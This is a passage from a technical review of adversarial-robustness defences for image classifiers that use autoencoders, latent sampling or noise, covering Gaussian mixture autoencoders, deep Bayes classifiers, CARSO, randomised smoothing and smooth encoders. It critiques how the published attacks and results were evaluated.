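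The classifier rejects an image if its code is too far from the nearest centre or if the reconstruction differs too much from the input. Suppose an attacker alters a 3 so that its code lands on the centre for 8. The image passes the first test but fails the second, because the decoder outputs an 8 while the input still looks like a 3. To pass both tests, the attacker needs a code near the centre for 8 that decodes to a 3. Ghosh and colleagues expected such codes to be rare because the latent space is small and training covers it densely.

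They tested the design on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on COIL-100, which has 100 objects photographed from different angles. The last three columns show the results with rejection.

| Dataset | Accuracy without rejection | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67% | 97.97% | 0.22% | 1.81% |
| SVHN | 95.06% | 92.80% | 4.58% | 2.62% |
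| COIL-100 | 99.89% | 98.40% | 0% | 1.60% |

The first attacks targeted only the encoder. Under FGSM on MNIST, the share of images accepted with a wrong label never exceeded 3.89%, and on all three datasets the classifier rejected every image made with PGD. Ghosh and colleagues recognised that these attacks did not use the decoder and that a serious test had to include it.

Their white-box attack minimised the sum of the reconstruction error, the distance to a chosen wrong centre and the size of the change to the image. The first two terms rose steeply beyond the rejection thresholds. They ran the attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST and SVHN, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The classifier either labelled each resulting image correctly or rejected it.

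The perfect score on SVHN is hard to believe. The classifier accepts but mislabels 4.58% of unaltered SVHN images, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 46 of them. For each of these, one of the nine target classes is the wrong label that the classifier already assigns, so the attack would succeed by leaving the image unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention restricting the sample to correctly classified images. If they did not, the attack failed even where success required no change. The attack also penalised large perturbations but set no fixed limit on them, so it could in principle have turned an image into a real image of the target class, which would usually pass both tests. The complete lack of successes is therefore better evidence of a weak search than of a robust classifier.

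The decoder can also recover a label for a rejected image. The classifier searches the latent space for the code whose reconstruction best matches the image, then assigns the label of the centre nearest to that code. This method gave 97% accuracy on MNIST images altered by FGSM with a limit of 0.06 and 87% at 0.30. It also correctly labelled 110 of the 181 unaltered test images that the classifier had rejected.

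The method needs more computation as the number of classes grows. The search can get stuck, so Ghosh and colleagues start one from every class centre, which takes ten searches per rejected image for digits and 1,000 for ImageNet. The basic version also needs as many latent variables as classes, although other arrangements of the centres can avoid this. The most serious limit is the quality of the reconstructions. The test works only if a picture of the wrong class differs from the input by more than the decoder's usual error. A 3 and an 8 differ by enough, but two similar breeds of dog may differ by less than the blur in the reconstruction. COIL-100 has 100 classes, but each contains only a single object. Ghosh and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to ImageNet.

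### Scoring each class by likelihood

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, made the decoder part of the classifier. Whereas an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image, their "deep Bayes" classifiers estimate the joint probability of the image and each label, p(x, y), and choose the label with the highest value. An altered photograph of a cat might still score higher as a dog than as a cat, but that score should be unusually low for a dog picture, so a detector could flag the image.

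They compared several ways of connecting the image, the label and the latent code z. The most robust was GBZ, in which the code generates both the image and the label. To score class y, GBZ runs an encoder that receives the image and the candidate label, and draws ten codes. The score for each code is

log p(x|z) + log p(y|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x,y).

The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces the image from the code, and the second measures how well the code predicts the label. The last two compare the code's probability under the prior with its probability under the encoder, which corrects for drawing codes from the encoder. GBZ then averages the exponentials of the ten scores and takes the logarithm. Classifying one image into ten classes therefore takes 100 codes, and the computation grows with the number of classes.

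Li and colleagues also built three kinds of detector. One rejects images with a low overall likelihood p(x), and another rejects those with a low likelihood for the predicted class. The third uses the KL divergence to reject images whose class probabilities are unlike those of training images with the same label.

On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, GBZ kept 30.8% accuracy under PGD, and the other three generative designs kept between 5.5% and 8.9%. A variant of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, lowered GBZ to 5.0%. Most of the images that GBZ still classified correctly under PGD therefore had adversarial versions within the limit that a slightly different search could find. Momentum also strengthened the attack on a two-class task of telling aeroplanes from frogs, where GBZ kept 65.6% under PGD and 37.6% with momentum at a limit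 of 0.1.

To check for gradient masking, Li and colleagues attacked the classifier with adversarial images transferred from substitute networks and with a method that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. Both attacks did worse than PGD, so Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely.

They also designed an attack on the classifier and detector together, which averaged over sets of random codes and added a penalty for triggering the detector. The table shows results for GBZ on MNIST at a limit of 0.2, with the detector that checks the likelihood for the predicted class. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

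| Weight on evading the detector | Accuracy | Share of errors detected | Undetected errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that the attack could not fool the detector and the classifier at once, because evading the detector raised the classifier's accuracy. But at a weight of 1 the attack fooled both on 22% of images, and an attacker who tried every weight on each image would succeed at least that often.

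The purely generative approach did not work well on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, two of the designs stayed below 50% accuracy even on clean images. Li and colleagues therefore modelled the internal features of VGG16, a pretrained classifier, instead of pixels. This raised clean accuracy to around 90%, but the generative model no longer received the image itself as input.

### How the deep Bayes classifier fell

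Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, including GBZ. The original evaluation of GBZ already contained a warning sign, since attacks with a limit of 0.5 on MNIST had not reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The team worked from the released code and models instead of the theory, and suspected that some of the four terms in GBZ's score would matter more than others.

Using more PGD steps and more random codes had little effect at first. Accuracy on MNIST then fell below 50% under plain random changes to the pixels, with thousands of attempts per image. The drop came from the classifier's own randomness rather than the changes. With only ten codes per class, its scores varied so much that it mislabelled an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. At those rates, submitting the same clean image ten times would produce at least one error with a probability of 40% to 65%. Drawing more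 codes would fix this but slow down every prediction.

To find images that reliably fooled the classifier, Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms across the classes. Only the label term, log p(y|z), made much difference. The reconstruction error, which was supposed to check the image's plausibility, barely changed between classes and so had very little effect on the label. In practice GBZ classified much as VIB does, by predicting the label from a random code.

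They therefore dropped the other three terms and ran ordinary PGD on the label term, averaging over 100 codes instead of ten. This lowered accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (at a limit of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255). The images also fooled the original classifier with its ten codes, so their success did not depend on a favourable random sample of codes.

Tramèr and colleagues then turned to the detector based on KL divergence, which had performed best. It caught only 20% of the MNIST attacks and 10% of the CIFAR-10 attacks, even before they tried to evade it. Adding its KL divergence to the attack's loss was slow and did not work. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded by picking a clean image from another class and altering the attacked image until its VGG16 features matched those of the clean image. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

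The feature attack would probably defeat the likelihood detectors on CIFAR-10 as well. Everything after VGG16 depends only on its features, so if an adversarial image's features match those of a clean frog image, the rest of the system cannot distinguish the two. On MNIST the generative model works on pixels, and Tramèr and colleagues did not report attacks on the two likelihood detectors there.

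On MNIST, each adversarial image had a 90% chance of fooling both the classifier and the KL detector. The 10% failure rate could have come from the classifier's randomness, since the classifier also mislabelled clean images up to 10% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by fixing the random codes, which left clean accuracy unchanged. The attack then succeeded on every image. It followed the gradient of the label term, without a combined loss, and stopped as soon as the detector accepted the result.

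### CARSO: redrawing the image from a classifier's activations

Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi (2025), in *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use the decoder to clean the image. Their system, CARSO, starts from a WideResNet-28-10 that other researchers had already trained adversarially, and leaves its weights unchanged. It classifies an image in four steps:

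1. The classifier processes the image, and CARSO records the activations of 26 of its layers.
2. Small networks compress these activations into 512 numbers.
3. A decoder combines the 512 numbers with 128 random latent values and draws a cleaned image. It does this eight times with different random values.
4. The same classifier scores all eight images, and CARSO combines the scores into one prediction.

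The decoder comes from a conditional variational autoencoder, so it receives the activations along with the latent code. During training, an encoder also receives the image, and the usual KL divergence pulls its distribution towards the standard normal prior. The target is always the clean image, even when the input is adversarial. After training, CARSO discards the encoder and draws the latent values from the prior, so their distribution is the same for every image and the input affects the result only through the activations.

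Ballarin and colleagues chose this type of decoder partly because it is easy to attack. An attacker can compute exact gradients through the whole system, which is much harder with the diffusion models that many recent image purifiers use. The drawbacks are blurrier images and lower accuracy on unaltered images.

The end-to-end attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which runs AutoPGD with two different losses for 100 steps each and averages every gradient over 20 random draws. The table compares CARSO under this attack with its own classifier under standard AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in both cases. TinyImageNet-200 is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

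| Dataset | Classifier alone, clean | Classifier alone, robust | CARSO, clean | CARSO, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 86.86% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 68.06% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 65.19% | 31.30% | 56.32% | 53.56% |

If these figures are right, CARSO is more robust on CIFAR-10 than the best adversarially trained networks, which reach about 74% to 75%, and much more robust than earlier defences on CIFAR-100. Ballarin and colleagues put the previous best on CIFAR-100 at 42.67% for adversarial training and 46.09% for purification. Under a second attack on CIFAR-10, PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, CARSO's accuracy was 76.89%.

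### The rule that combines the scores

The CIFAR-100 result is suspicious because the attack hardly did anything. It lowered CARSO's accuracy by 1.4 points, and standard AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the classifier inside it by almost 35. The likely reason is the unusual way CARSO combines its eight sets of scores. If l_ck is the score of class c for cleaned image k, the final probability of the class is

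P(c) = exp(Σₖ exp(l_ck)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ballarin and colleagues also tested two ordinary rules, averaging the scores and averaging the probabilities.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARSO's rule | 86.86% | 76.13% | 68.06% | 66.65% |
| Average of scores | 86.88% | 0.86% | 68.08% | 4.36% |
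| Average of probabilities | 86.88% | 0.92% | 68.07% | 4.39% |
| Majority vote | 86.91% | 86.02% | 68.05% | 66.98% |

They take the comparison as proof that their rule is central to CARSO's robustness. They explain that no single cleaned image can rule out the correct class under this rule, because the exponential of a score can't fall below zero, however far an attacker lowers the score.

But the rule is weak in the other direction, because one image with a high score can outweigh several others. Suppose seven cleaned images give the correct class a score of 3 and a wrong class a score of 0, while the eighth gives the wrong class 5 and the correct class 0. The sums of exponentials are 155 for the wrong class and 142 for the correct one, so the rule chooses the wrong class. Averaging the probabilities would have chosen the correct class easily. Ballarin and colleagues argue that Z dampens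 the effect of a raised score, but Z is the same for every class, so it can't change which class is chosen.

Apart from such cases, the rules nearly always agree. CARSO picks the class with the largest sum of exp(l_ck), and averaging the probabilities does the same after dividing each cleaned image's terms by their total. If an attack makes the classifier score the same wrong class above the correct one on every cleaned image, CARSO's rule must also give a wrong label. So it is hard to see how adversarial images could exist for 99% of the CIFAR-10 test set under averaging but for only 24% under CARSO's rule.

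A better explanation is that the double exponential flattens the loss. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier scores the correct one at 2 and the other at 1 on all eight cleaned images. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct class 73%, and the cross-entropy is 0.31. Under CARSO's rule the sums differ by 37, and the cross-entropy is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. This is the same kind of plateau that could have stalled attacks on CEB, but much flatter.

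Some evidence suggests that CARSO's rule does not mask gradients. AutoAttack's diagnostics gave no warning for it, and one of AutoAttack's two losses uses differences between class scores, which may be less affected by the plateau. Accuracy also fell below chance when Ballarin and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to 0.95, but at that limit an attacker can replace almost the whole image, so even a poor attack may succeed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* also found that a random defence can pass such checks while masking its gradients.

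With the majority vote, more than 99% of gradients were zero or undefined, so Ballarin and colleagues rightly dismissed the resulting robust accuracy as a product of gradient masking. On CIFAR-100 that accuracy was 66.98%, only a third of a point above the 66.65% they report for CARSO, so the attack on CARSO was barely more effective than one with almost no usable gradients.

An attacker could settle the matter by building adversarial images against the version that averages probabilities, then showing them to CARSO with its original rule. Ballarin and colleagues do not report this test, or one with Square. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent attack on CARSO.

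Attacks on other purifiers show why the test matters. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its true gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed when the attacker computed gradients through a substitute for the purifier. Two other models with more realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy under the same attacks. *PurSAMERE* proposes a deterministic purifier because random ones become less robust once the attacker knows both the system and its random draws.

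### What an adversarially trained start adds

The Gaussian mixture autoencoder and the deep Bayes classifiers have no adversarial training, so the generative model is their only protection. Once Tramèr and colleagues found a way around that model, a small change to the pixels could produce a wrong label. CARSO's classifier, by contrast, keeps 67.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by itself, measured with the standard version of AutoAttack on a deterministic network.

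But CARSO is not automatically as robust as its adversarially trained classifier. The classifier sees only the decoder's versions of the original image, and adversarial training did not prepare it for an attacker who can control the decoder's output. The effect can be large. In the results with averaging, the classifier scores 67.73% alone and 0.92% behind the decoder.

Ballarin and colleagues also replaced one or both copies of the classifier with an ordinary network. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

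| Network that supplies the activations | Network that labels the cleaned images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 86.86% | 76.13% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 88.92% | 79.75% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.14% | 70.70% |

With two ordinary networks, the attack lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. Training the decoder on adversarial images could explain some real robustness, but ordinary networks normally score about 0% at this limit. The best result came from an ordinary network in the first position, where the activations should be easiest for an attacker to manipulate. Both results are easier to explain if the combining rule obstructed the attack in every version.

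A safer way to combine the two parts would be to have the adversarially trained classifier also label the original image, and to reject the image if CARSO disagrees. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker would then have to fool the classifier directly. AutoAttack does this on 32.27% of CIFAR-10 images, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The decoder could lower that share but not raise it, although an attacker could still force rejections.

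## Whether averaging over latent samples smooths the decision boundary

Averaging over latent samples makes a classifier's output change more gradually, but only as a function of the latent mean. An attacker changes pixels, and the encoder can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in the mean. The effect of averaging on smoothness in pixel space therefore depends on the encoder, which neither the averaging nor the prior directly constrains.

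### A limit on the slope

Let h(z) be the head's output for one class, a number between 0 and 1. It can be a class probability or a vote, which is 1 if the head picks the class and 0 if it doesn't. With noise of a fixed scale σ on every latent variable, the averaged output is

H(μ) = E[h(μ + σε)].

However jagged h is, the slope of H is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. This is the peak height of the bell curve that describes the noise around μ. Moving μ by a tiny distance d shifts the curve sideways and moves an amount of probability equal to d times that height from one side to the other. Since h differs by at most 1 between any two places, the average can't change by more than the probability moved. A head that jumps from 0 to 1 reaches this limit at the jump. WCA-Net's bound contains the same constant for the same reason.

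Cohen and colleagues mention a stronger version of this result from later work, in which the slope of Φ⁻¹(H) is at most 1/σ. (Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.) Confident predictions are therefore safer than the simple limit guarantees. If H is 0.99, moving the mean by one σ can lower it to no less than about 0.91.

A network that predicts from the latent mean doesn't average over samples, so averaging can't smooth its decision boundary. CEB turns off its noise at test time, and turning off the noise in VIB made no noticeable difference to the 2016 results, so test-time averaging can't explain the robustness reported for either.

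### Linear heads

Averaging can make the slope gentler without moving the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that averaging over normally distributed noise leaves every decision of a two-class linear classifier unchanged. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so most samples fall on the same side of the boundary as the mean.

VIB and the main FLSS networks have linear heads, so the boundary between any two classes is already flat in latent space. Averaging over latent samples makes the class probabilities change more gradually as the latent mean crosses the boundary, but with two classes it doesn't move the boundary. With ten classes, some samples can land in a third class, so averaging can shift the boundaries where several classes meet.

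A one-layer head can't produce a jagged decision boundary in the feature space where FLSS adds its noise. This is a problem for the diagram that Addepalli and colleagues used to explain FLSS, in which voting smooths a jagged boundary in that space. If the boundary is jagged in pixel space, the jaggedness comes from the encoder, which runs before the noise is added.

### How far the encoder stretches a change

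Let L be the encoder's largest stretch, meaning the greatest possible ratio between the distance the latent mean moves and the distance the image moves. Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant. The slope of the whole classifier, from pixels to averaged output, is then at most

L / (σ√(2π)).

If an attacker changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255, the L2 distance is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. With σ = 1 and L = 1, the averaged output can change by at most 1.74 × 0.4, or about 0.69. (The exact limit for this distance is 0.62.) With L = 10, the formula gives 6.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

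Even with the figure of 0.69, the guarantee covers only confident predictions. With two classes and L = 1, the stronger version of the bound guarantees the label only if the averaged output for the correct class is above 95.9%.

The true L of a deep network is hard to compute. Multiplying together the maximum stretch of each layer gives an upper limit, but this limit grows quickly with depth. For eighteen layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5, it is about 1,500, even if the network's actual stretch is far smaller. When the bound is too loose to be useful, the averaging argument gives no reason to think the classifier is robust, though this doesn't prove that it is fragile.

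### What the prior adds

The KL divergence from the prior penalises tiny variances and very large means, both of which reduce the effect of the noise. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1, for example, raises the limit on the slope tenfold but adds about 1.8 nats of KL divergence per latent variable.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) describes the same problem in another defence, PixelDP, which adds noise of fixed size inside a network. Without a constraint, training scales up the layers before the noise until the robustness guarantee no longer holds. PixelDP prevents this by directly limiting how much those layers can amplify changes in their input.

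A KL penalty is a weaker safeguard, because it depends only on the encoder's output for the training images. Suppose there is one latent variable with σ = 1, and the encoder places training images of class A at μ = 2 and those of class B at μ = −2. The KL divergence is 2 nats for every image. Now compare two encoders that both fit this description:

- The first moves from 2 to −2 steadily over an L2 distance of 10, so its stretch is 0.4. An attack of size 1.74 lowers the mean of a class A image to about 1.3, and a single sample is wrong about 10% of the time.
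- The second makes the same move within a distance of 0.1, right next to a class A training image. Its stretch is 40. The attack brings the mean to −2, and a single sample is wrong 98% of the time.

Both encoders have the same training loss, though gradient descent may still favour the first. A term that compares the codes of clean and attacked images, such as KL₂ in FLSS, does distinguish between the encoders.

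### Noise that varies with the image

The slope limit assumes a fixed σ. In VIB and FLSS the encoder also predicts σ, so an attacker can change it along with the mean. For a small change, this adds at most 0.48 times the relative change in σ for each latent variable, and these contributions can add up. σ also differs between variables, and the smallest σ sets the slope limit. If one variable out of 512 has σ = 0.01, the limit rises to about 40, and an attack on that variable encounters almost no noise.

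The mean seems to matter more than σ. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, attacked autoencoders trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They let the altered image affect only the mean, only σ, or both, and most of the damage to the reconstructions came through the mean. They measured this on 25 images per autoencoder. Attackers have an extra reason to shrink σ, however, when a classifier can reject images because the votes are scattered.

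### Certificates from noise in the pixels

Randomised smoothing avoids the encoder problem by adding noise of fixed size to the pixels. Nothing comes before the noise to stretch the attacker's change, so L is 1 by construction. If the network picks the leading class with probability p_A under noise, and the runner-up with probability p_B, then Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees the label within an L2 distance of

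R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem assumes nothing about the network, which can be arbitrarily large and irregular. But the network has to recognise images under heavy noise, which lowers accuracy. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each distance.

| L2 distance | Noise, σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
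| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so a better attack can't reduce it. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the probabilities from a finite number of samples. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 samples that all agree certify a distance of about 3.8σ. FLSS draws 100 samples, which would certify only 1.5σ in latent space if they all agreed. Even with σ = 1 and an encoder that never stretched distances, that would fall short of the 1.74 needed for CIFAR-10.

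### Certificates from noise inside the network

The same theorem works in latent space if the encoder stretches distances by at most a known factor L. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, compute the certified distance around the latent code and divide it by L to get the distance in pixel space. Their encoder keeps L at or below 1 by using orthogonal convolutions, which preserve L2 distances, and an activation function that only sorts values within small groups. The noise has a fixed σ, and there is no prior. The encoder's design prevents the network from scaling up its codes to make the noise negligible.

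Zeng and colleagues wanted to save computation, as FLSS does by adding noise late in the network. They varied how many of a ResNet-18's 18 layers came before the noise. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with σ = 0.25.

| Constrained layers before the noise | Accuracy if trained without noise | Accuracy with noise | Average certified L2 distance | Seconds to certify an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
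| None (noise on pixels) | 93.15% | 80.78% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 91.26% | 79.70% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
| 9 | 86.92% | 77.56% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| 13 | 79.40% | 71.32% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

Moving the noise inside the network made certification faster but gave almost no extra robustness, and the results got worse with depth. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are hard to train and that the limit on stretching restricts what they can learn. FLSS puts its noise just before the last layer, so nearly the whole network would need this constraint. The certified distances were also small, averaging no more than about 0.56 in any setting of the CIFAR-10 experiments, a third of 1.74.

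They report a similar pattern on ImageNet, where the time per image roughly halved and the average certified distance fell by 9% to 19%. Their ImageNet accuracies are hard to compare with other work. With σ = 1 on the pixels, they report 69.19% and Cohen and colleagues report 44%, so the two groups may have measured accuracy differently.

The PixelDP paper also recommends adding the noise early, because bounds on the stretch become looser with each layer and don't work well with batch normalisation. One of its designs trains a small noisy autoencoder with a guarantee, places it in front of an ordinary classifier, and fine-tunes the two together. The guarantee carries over to the classifier because later processing can't undo the protection. This design made it possible to certify a pretrained ImageNet network, but the guarantee comes from calibrated noise added after layers with a known stretch,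 not from a KL penalty.

### Autoencoders with a stronger KL penalty

A prior could still make an encoder smoother, even if the loss doesn't guarantee it. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) explains why it might. An autoencoder without noise can act like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes represent unrelated images. Adding noise makes the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder reconstructs images better if overlapping codes belong to similar ones. Training a classifier with noise encourages this less, because images with overlapping codes only need to share a label.

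Camuto and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. They call a reconstruction robust if it is more likely than not to stay within a chosen distance r of the original reconstruction. The size of change that an image can withstand is then at least about

σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

Here σ_min is the smallest noise scale among the latent variables, and p is the probability that noise alone keeps the reconstruction within r. ‖J‖ measures how strongly the latent mean responds to small changes in the pixels, so it takes the place of L near a given image. With σ_min = 0.5, p = 0.9 and ‖J‖ = 2, the formula gives 0.32. The formula is reliable only where the encoder is close to linear, so it isn't a full certificate.

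They then measured these quantities across MNIST for autoencoders with different weights β on the KL penalty. As β rose, the noise grew, the encoder's response to pixel changes shrank, and the images could withstand larger changes. This is the best direct evidence that a stronger prior can smooth an encoder. In a separate experiment, adding a constant to σ also increased robustness. But a very large β ruins the reconstructions, so even an unaltered image fails the test. Willetts and colleagues found a similar limit with the β-TCVAE, a variant that penalises dependence between the latent variables. Attacks became harder as β rose, but in many cases became easier again when β was too high.

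Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, found much less benefit. They trained models with β set to 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust one. For the classification tests, they trained a linear classifier on the mean latent codes and attacked it. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.1 or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

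| Autoencoder | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.2 | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 8% | 5% | 78% | 0% |
| Higher β | 90% | 11% | 1% | 80% | 0% |
| β-TCVAE | 86% | 5% | 3% | 84% | 0% |

The differences under attack are within a few percentage points, about the size of the reported uncertainty. A higher β made the reconstruction of an attacked image more like the original one on MNIST, which agrees with Camuto and colleagues, but less like it on Fashion-MNIST.

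The two groups mostly measured different things, so both could be right. A higher β can make the encoder less sensitive and limit the damage to a reconstruction, but an attack can still push the code across a classifier's boundary. Kuzina and colleagues' accuracy figures are more relevant to defending classifiers, although they cover simple images and a classifier that wasn't used to train the encoder.

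### Penalising a non-smooth encoder directly

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, traced the weakness to the autoencoder's training loss. They built a toy model with a finite set of possible images and codes, small enough to display as a table of probabilities. After training, the decoder was smooth, but the encoder was not. The encoder's settings for any image missing from the training data had no effect on the loss, so they stayed at their random starting values. A real encoder will behave less arbitrarily because it shares its weights across all images, but its loss still doesn't directly constrain how it encodes images missing from the training data.

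To address this, they use PGD during training to search for a image near each training image whose latent distribution is as far as possible from the original's. They then add a penalty to the loss on the distance between the two distributions. This is adversarial training applied to the encoder, without labels.

To test the result, they froze the encoder and trained ordinary linear classifiers on its mean codes. The classifiers predicted 17 attributes of face photographs from the CelebA dataset, and the attack on them used 100 steps of PGD with ten restarts and a perturbation limit of 0.1. With a standard variational autoencoder, accuracy under attack was 0% for every attribute. With the smooth encoder, it ranged from 0.6% for lipstick to 86.5% for baldness, and accuracy on unattacked images hardly changed.

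The highest figures are less impressive than they look, because few people in the photographs are bald and a classifier that nearly always answers "not bald" is both accurate and hard to fool. For smiling, gender and lipstick, where this shortcut doesn't work, accuracy under attack was about 1% or less. Digits provide better evidence, since guessing would be right only one time in ten. In figures that Kuzina and colleagues compiled for coloured MNIST digits, an encoder trained with an attack limit of 0.1 kept 89% accuracy at that limit but only 2% at 0.2. One trained at 0.2 kept 87% at 0.2. The penalty seems to smooth the encoder only within the range that the training attack searches. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the source of these figures, because its reconstruction errors were about five times their own, but they did not specifically dispute the accuracies.

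Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, applied a similar idea to an autoencoder with a deterministic encoder. They added noise to the codes only during training, and kept the codes of attacked images close to those of the originals. They attacked classifiers trained on the codes of several autoencoders, with an L2 limit of 1. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 59% for the standard variational autoencoder, 61% for the β-TCVAE, 69% for Cemgil and colleagues' smooth encoder and 92% for their own. The attack pulled each code towards that of another image instead of targeting the classifier, so all four figures are probably too high. Even so, the two methods that trained on attacked images had the highest accuracy, and the better of them has no random layer at test time.

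### Diagrams, plots and measurements

Much of the evidence for smoother boundaries in classifiers is illustrative. The jagged boundary in the FLSS paper is drawn, not measured from a trained network. Alemi and colleagues plotted overlapping ellipses for VIB from real data, but these show where the encoder places clean images, not how it treats altered ones. Cemgil and colleagues use a toy model to demonstrate a gap in the loss, and they use attacks to measure how that gap affects classification.

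Plots of the loss come closer to measuring smoothness, but they cover only a few images and directions, and their results disagree. Korshunova and colleagues found mostly flat surfaces around images for a CEB network, while Eustratiadis and colleagues found rough ones for several noisy networks. The loss can also be flat around an image even when the decision boundary is nearby. Camuto and colleagues measured smoothness across a whole dataset, but for the encoders of autoencoders, not for a classifier's decision boundary.

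The most direct test of averaging compares one trained network's predictions from the mean with its predictions by vote over samples. For FLSS on CIFAR-10, voting with doubled noise raised robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by almost three. Without the prior, voting appeared to lower robust accuracy. However, sampling clearly helped VIB in Korshunova and colleagues' toy problem with a hundred weak features.

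## How random sampling misdirects gradient attacks

Sampling can raise measured robustness without moving the decision boundary at all. An attacker computes a perturbation with one set of noise draws, and the classifier then labels the image with another set. A perturbation that suits the attacker's draws may point in a poor direction for the classifier's. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when an attack fails for this reason. (Asja Fischer is not the Fischer who co-developed CEB.)

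### When a prediction survives

Their main theorem covers classifiers whose class scores are linear in the pixels. With the draws used for prediction, let m be the margin on the clean image, meaning the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. Let g be the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels. The ideal attack moves directly against g, but the attacker doesn't know g and chooses some perturbation δ at an angle α to the ideal direction. This lowers the margin by ‖g‖·‖δ‖·cos α. If both sets of draws label the clean image correctly, the prediction survives exactly when, for every wrong class,

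m / (‖g‖ cos α) > ‖δ‖.

The left side is the distance to the decision boundary in the direction the attacker chose. If cos α is zero or negative, the boundary with that class is infinitely far away in that direction.

Suppose the margin is 3, the gradient norm is 2 and the attack has length 2. An attacker who knew the random draws used for the prediction could align the attack with the gradient (cos α = 1). The boundary would then be 1.5 away, so the attack would succeed. At an angle of 60 degrees, cos α is 0.5 and the boundary is 3 away, so the attack fails. The attack succeeds only at angles below about 41 degrees.

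Real networks are nonlinear, but on 100 FashionMNIST images the linear condition still matched the measured accuracy well for small perturbations. A second theorem accounts for curvature, but its guarantee covered almost no images for larger perturbations.

### Four consequences

Däubener and Fischer draw four conclusions from the condition, and a small example can illustrate them all. Suppose the gradient for each draw is a shared mean of length 1 plus a random part of length 3. Suppose also that the random parts of different draws are at right angles to each other, which is roughly true of independent noise in thousands of dimensions. The attacker averages the gradient over some number of draws and takes one step in the direction of the average.

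| Draws used by the attacker | Cosine, one prediction draw | Cosine, 100 prediction draws | Margin lost per unit of attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

An attack gets stronger when it averages the gradient over more random draws, because the random parts cancel and leave the mean. But the cosine between the attack's gradient and the classifier's never reaches 1, even with unlimited attack draws, because the classifier's own draws remain random. Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker can reduce the effect of randomness but not remove it.

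The number of prediction draws hardly matters. Averaging over 100 draws instead of one brings the attack closer to the ideal direction but also shortens the classifier's gradient from 3.16 to 1.04. These changes cancel out, so the last column is the same for both.

High gradient variance and a short mean gradient help the defender. If the random part of the gradient had length 6, an attack using one draw would lower the margin by only 0.16 per unit.

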